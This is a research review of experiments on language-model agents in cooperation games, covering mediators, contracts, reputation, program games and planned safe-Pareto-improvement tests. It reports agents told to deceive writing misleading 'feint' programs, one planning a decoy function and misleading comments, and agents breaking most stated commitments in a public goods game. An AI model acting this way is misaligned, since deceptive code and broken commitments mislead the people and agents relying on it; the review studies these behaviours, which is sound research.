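A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar commitment device and decide whether to use it without thousands of practice games. This allowed Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, to compare several devices using the same agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. GPT-4o was already old at the time, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

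The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
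- **Public goods.** Three players can each contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns.

All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time when they played these games once with no device. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% in the public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but in CoopEval, Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected.

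### Delegating and signing

CoopEval includes two devices that work as conditional commitments. The first is a *mediator*, which plays on behalf of any player who delegates to it and follows a published rule based on how many players have delegated. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The agent's payoffs are then:

| Agent's choice | Counterpart delegates | Counterpart cooperates itself | Counterpart defects itself |
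|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, so the agent can do it without forecasting the other party's response, just as a spouse can hire a flexible lawyer in the divorce example. This depends on the mediator's rule. If the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, delegating would be an unconditional commitment to cooperate, and a counterpart could get a payoff of 3 by defecting.

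The second device is a *contract*, which sets payments between the players based on their actions. Signing is a conditional commitment because the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay 2 to the other player. Once both have signed, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A player who signs can still defect by making the payment, whereas a player who delegates gives up the choice of move.

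Each model also had to design and propose a mediator or contract, then vote for every proposal it approved of. One of the proposals with the most votes became available, and each model decided whether to use it, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

### Cooperation under each mechanism

CoopEval also tested two mechanisms without binding commitments. Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of playing again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, players get new partners every round and see those partners' recent history. A fuller version of reputation also shows how the partners' earlier partners behaved.

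The scores in the following table are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Score with all six models equally common | Score after selection | Prisoner's Dilemma payoff |
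|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | – | 1.41 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – | 1.36 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism in the table. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best. The differences in how well the mechanisms worked come from how the models used them.

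Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator, GPT-4o averaged 1.31, while the other models averaged between 1.75 and 2.08. GPT-4o sometimes correctly explained that delegating was the dominant choice but then randomised to "stay unpredictable".

Most of the mediators and contracts the models proposed were sound. Everyone delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium in 80–89% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game. The contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant in 81% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. A single good proposal was often enough, because the other models could vote for it.

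Contracts did not benefit every model. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Contract payments only move points between players, so some models gained at others' expense. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

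The selection column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and average payoffs fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and cooperation became almost universal. This result is encouraging but limited, because the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. A developer who trained a new model to exploit mediators or contracts might get a different result.

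### When partners change

Cooperation fell sharply when the models met new partners each round, even though they could see how those partners had behaved. In this reputation setting, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A model therefore had little to gain from building a good record.

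The fuller version gives the models more information, which lets a player distinguish a partner that defected to punish a defector from one that exploited a cooperator. In principle this should make cooperation easier to sustain, but the average score was lower than with the simple version. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt more than it helped.

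Both versions worked well in a stag hunt, where the models earned at least 4.89 out of a possible 5. They could evidently coordinate with strangers when cooperation was the best reply to cooperation. They had more trouble when cooperating meant giving up an immediate gain for a reward that depended on future partners.

### Whether the models forecast responses

To find out why the models acted as they did, Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. An equilibrium argument includes a forecast, usually of how a perfectly rational player would respond, but the actual counterpart might be GPT-4o, which randomises.

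Under repetition and reputation, the models also often considered whether they could influence or trust their co-players. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions or strategies. These considerations rarely appeared with mediators and contracts. An agent has no need to predict the counterpart's move if delegating is never worse or a contract makes cooperation dominant, so the absence of these considerations is not necessarily a failure to forecast.

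The analysis covers only each model's final decision, which is whether to delegate to a mediator or which move to make after everyone has signed a contract. It therefore leaves out the reasons for signing. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determined its choice.

Suppose that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma a partner either cooperates until the agent defects or always defects. With an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects expects 10 points with the first kind of partner and 4 with the second. An agent that always defects expects 7 and 5. Starting with cooperation is therefore better if the chance of meeting the first kind of partner is above 25%. This threshold rises to 43% if the chance of another round is 70%, and falls to 11% if it is 90%.

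An agent that reasoned this way would cooperate more readily when the game was likely to last longer. But under repetition, the models' payoffs barely changed with the chance of another round. Under the simple version of reputation, payoffs fell from 1.54 at a 70% chance to 1.32 at 90%. The models' choices seem to reflect that repetition favours cooperation, but not by how much.

Other experiments also suggest that models respond weakly to their co-players. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a collective loss. Some played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

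*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people. In Prisoner's Dilemma studies, people typically cooperate 20–50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all. People also tend to contribute less as a public goods game goes on, but only one model reproduced this decline. A simple program that matches others' contributions also reproduced it, with its contributions falling from 48% to 7% of its endowment. Some models may therefore cooperate or defect regardless of what others do, in which case a counterpart's commitment would have little effect on them.

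### Predicting a program from its code

Models do much better when researchers ask them directly for a prediction and show them the counterpart's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each one, the model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. To check that the models weren't relying on familiar names such as "tit-for-tat", the researchers also tested them on code with the comments removed and the names scrambled. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the models reasoning step by step:

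| Model | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Reasoning made the weaker models much more accurate. Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code when it had to answer without reasoning first. Programs that randomise were harder for all the models to predict. Developers have since released successors to the GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek models.

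Before committing, an agent needs to forecast both how the other program treats a cooperator (q in the earlier rule) and how it treats a defector (r). The test covers only the first. The correct answer is therefore the same for tit-for-tat and for a program that always cooperates, although only tit-for-tat gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

### Writing programs that read each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents play program games. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. Each program received the counterpart's current code as input, but the agents saw only the code from the previous stage, so they had to forecast how the counterpart would revise it.

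The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives: to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so using deception where it helped. GPT-4o classified the resulting strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their counterpart's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their counterparts most often, and only they regularly used *feints*, programs meant mainly to mislead. The agents told only to maximise their score mixed exploitation with defence.

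The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulation where successful types spread, the score-maximisers came to dominate the population in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three types of agent, not every program an agent could submit.

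One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move, choose its own move accordingly, and hide the calculation behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program makes the prediction but contains neither the decoy nor the comments. It also never reads the opponent's current code, because the agent wrote the greedy rule directly into the program. If the opponent had changed its rule in that stage, the forecast would have been wrong.

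The programs analysed each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents kept reacting to each other, but increasingly by rewriting their programs between stages or responding to earlier moves. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. The programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, often settling on variants of tit-for-tat, but grew more complex in the Coin Game until near the end. Although the agents could have used the opponent's code to make conditional commitments, they mostly came to rely on ordinary reciprocity.

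In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to independently write programs that cooperate with similar code. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. These results may not show that checking for similar code is much more robust than requiring identical code, because the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did this would cooperate throughout even if their code comparison were useless.

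### Choosing a commitment and keeping one

When a mediator makes the move for a model, high cooperation doesn't show that the model would keep its word without one. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often GPT, Claude and Llama agents broke commitments they had merely stated. In a ten-round public goods game, GPT broke 97% of them in the first round and 5% in the last. Claude went from 100% to 8%, while Llama stayed close to 90% throughout. But when the agents shared a common resource, Llama broke only 10% of its commitments on average, compared with 74% for GPT and 54% for Claude. A counterpart would have needed a record of the particular model in the particular game to judge how reliable such a statement was.

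CoopEval gives better evidence about choosing commitments than the program games, where every agent had to submit a program and the DeepSeek agents were told what kind to write. In CoopEval, the models could refuse to delegate or sign, and the stronger ones, at least, usually accepted good designs. But a well-designed mediator or contract removes most of the risk of accepting, so the models had little need to forecast the other party's response. The program games and CoopEval show that models can use conditional commitments, but they don't test whether a model would correctly judge when to bind itself first and rely on the counterpart's response.

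The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* faced a choice closer to this one. They could join an institution where members could pay to punish free-riders, or one that did not allow punishment. An agent that joined the first could be punished itself, and how much it gained depended on whether other members would pay to punish free-riders.

### Tests on safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), such as a demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. DiGiovanni's agenda describes tests for several kinds of failure:

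- **Commitments.** A model makes or recommends a commitment that could prevent a later SPI, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help.
- **Understanding.** Given an explanation of SPIs, a model still gives wrong answers to factual questions, such as whether a particular arrangement is one.
- **Reasoning.** A model rejects an SPI because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives, or is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.
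- **Deliberation.** A model makes a high-stakes commitment without first looking for relevant information, even though it has the time and tools to do so.

The tests would begin with conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then to richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The Center also plans to check whether models do better when the prompt includes material about SPIs. The agenda gives no test scores, only the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though they can help with some tasks.

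Such tests will be hard to score because refusing an SPI can be sensible, and counting every refusal as a failure would sometimes penalise a model for an accurate forecast. DiGiovanni's focus on clear-cut mistakes should help. The tests also include cases where the user asks for the harmful commitment, and these may reveal more about a model's obedience than about what it would choose for itself.

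DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. If the tests are uninformative, the Center would put more effort into theory and into preparing to use AI systems for the research.
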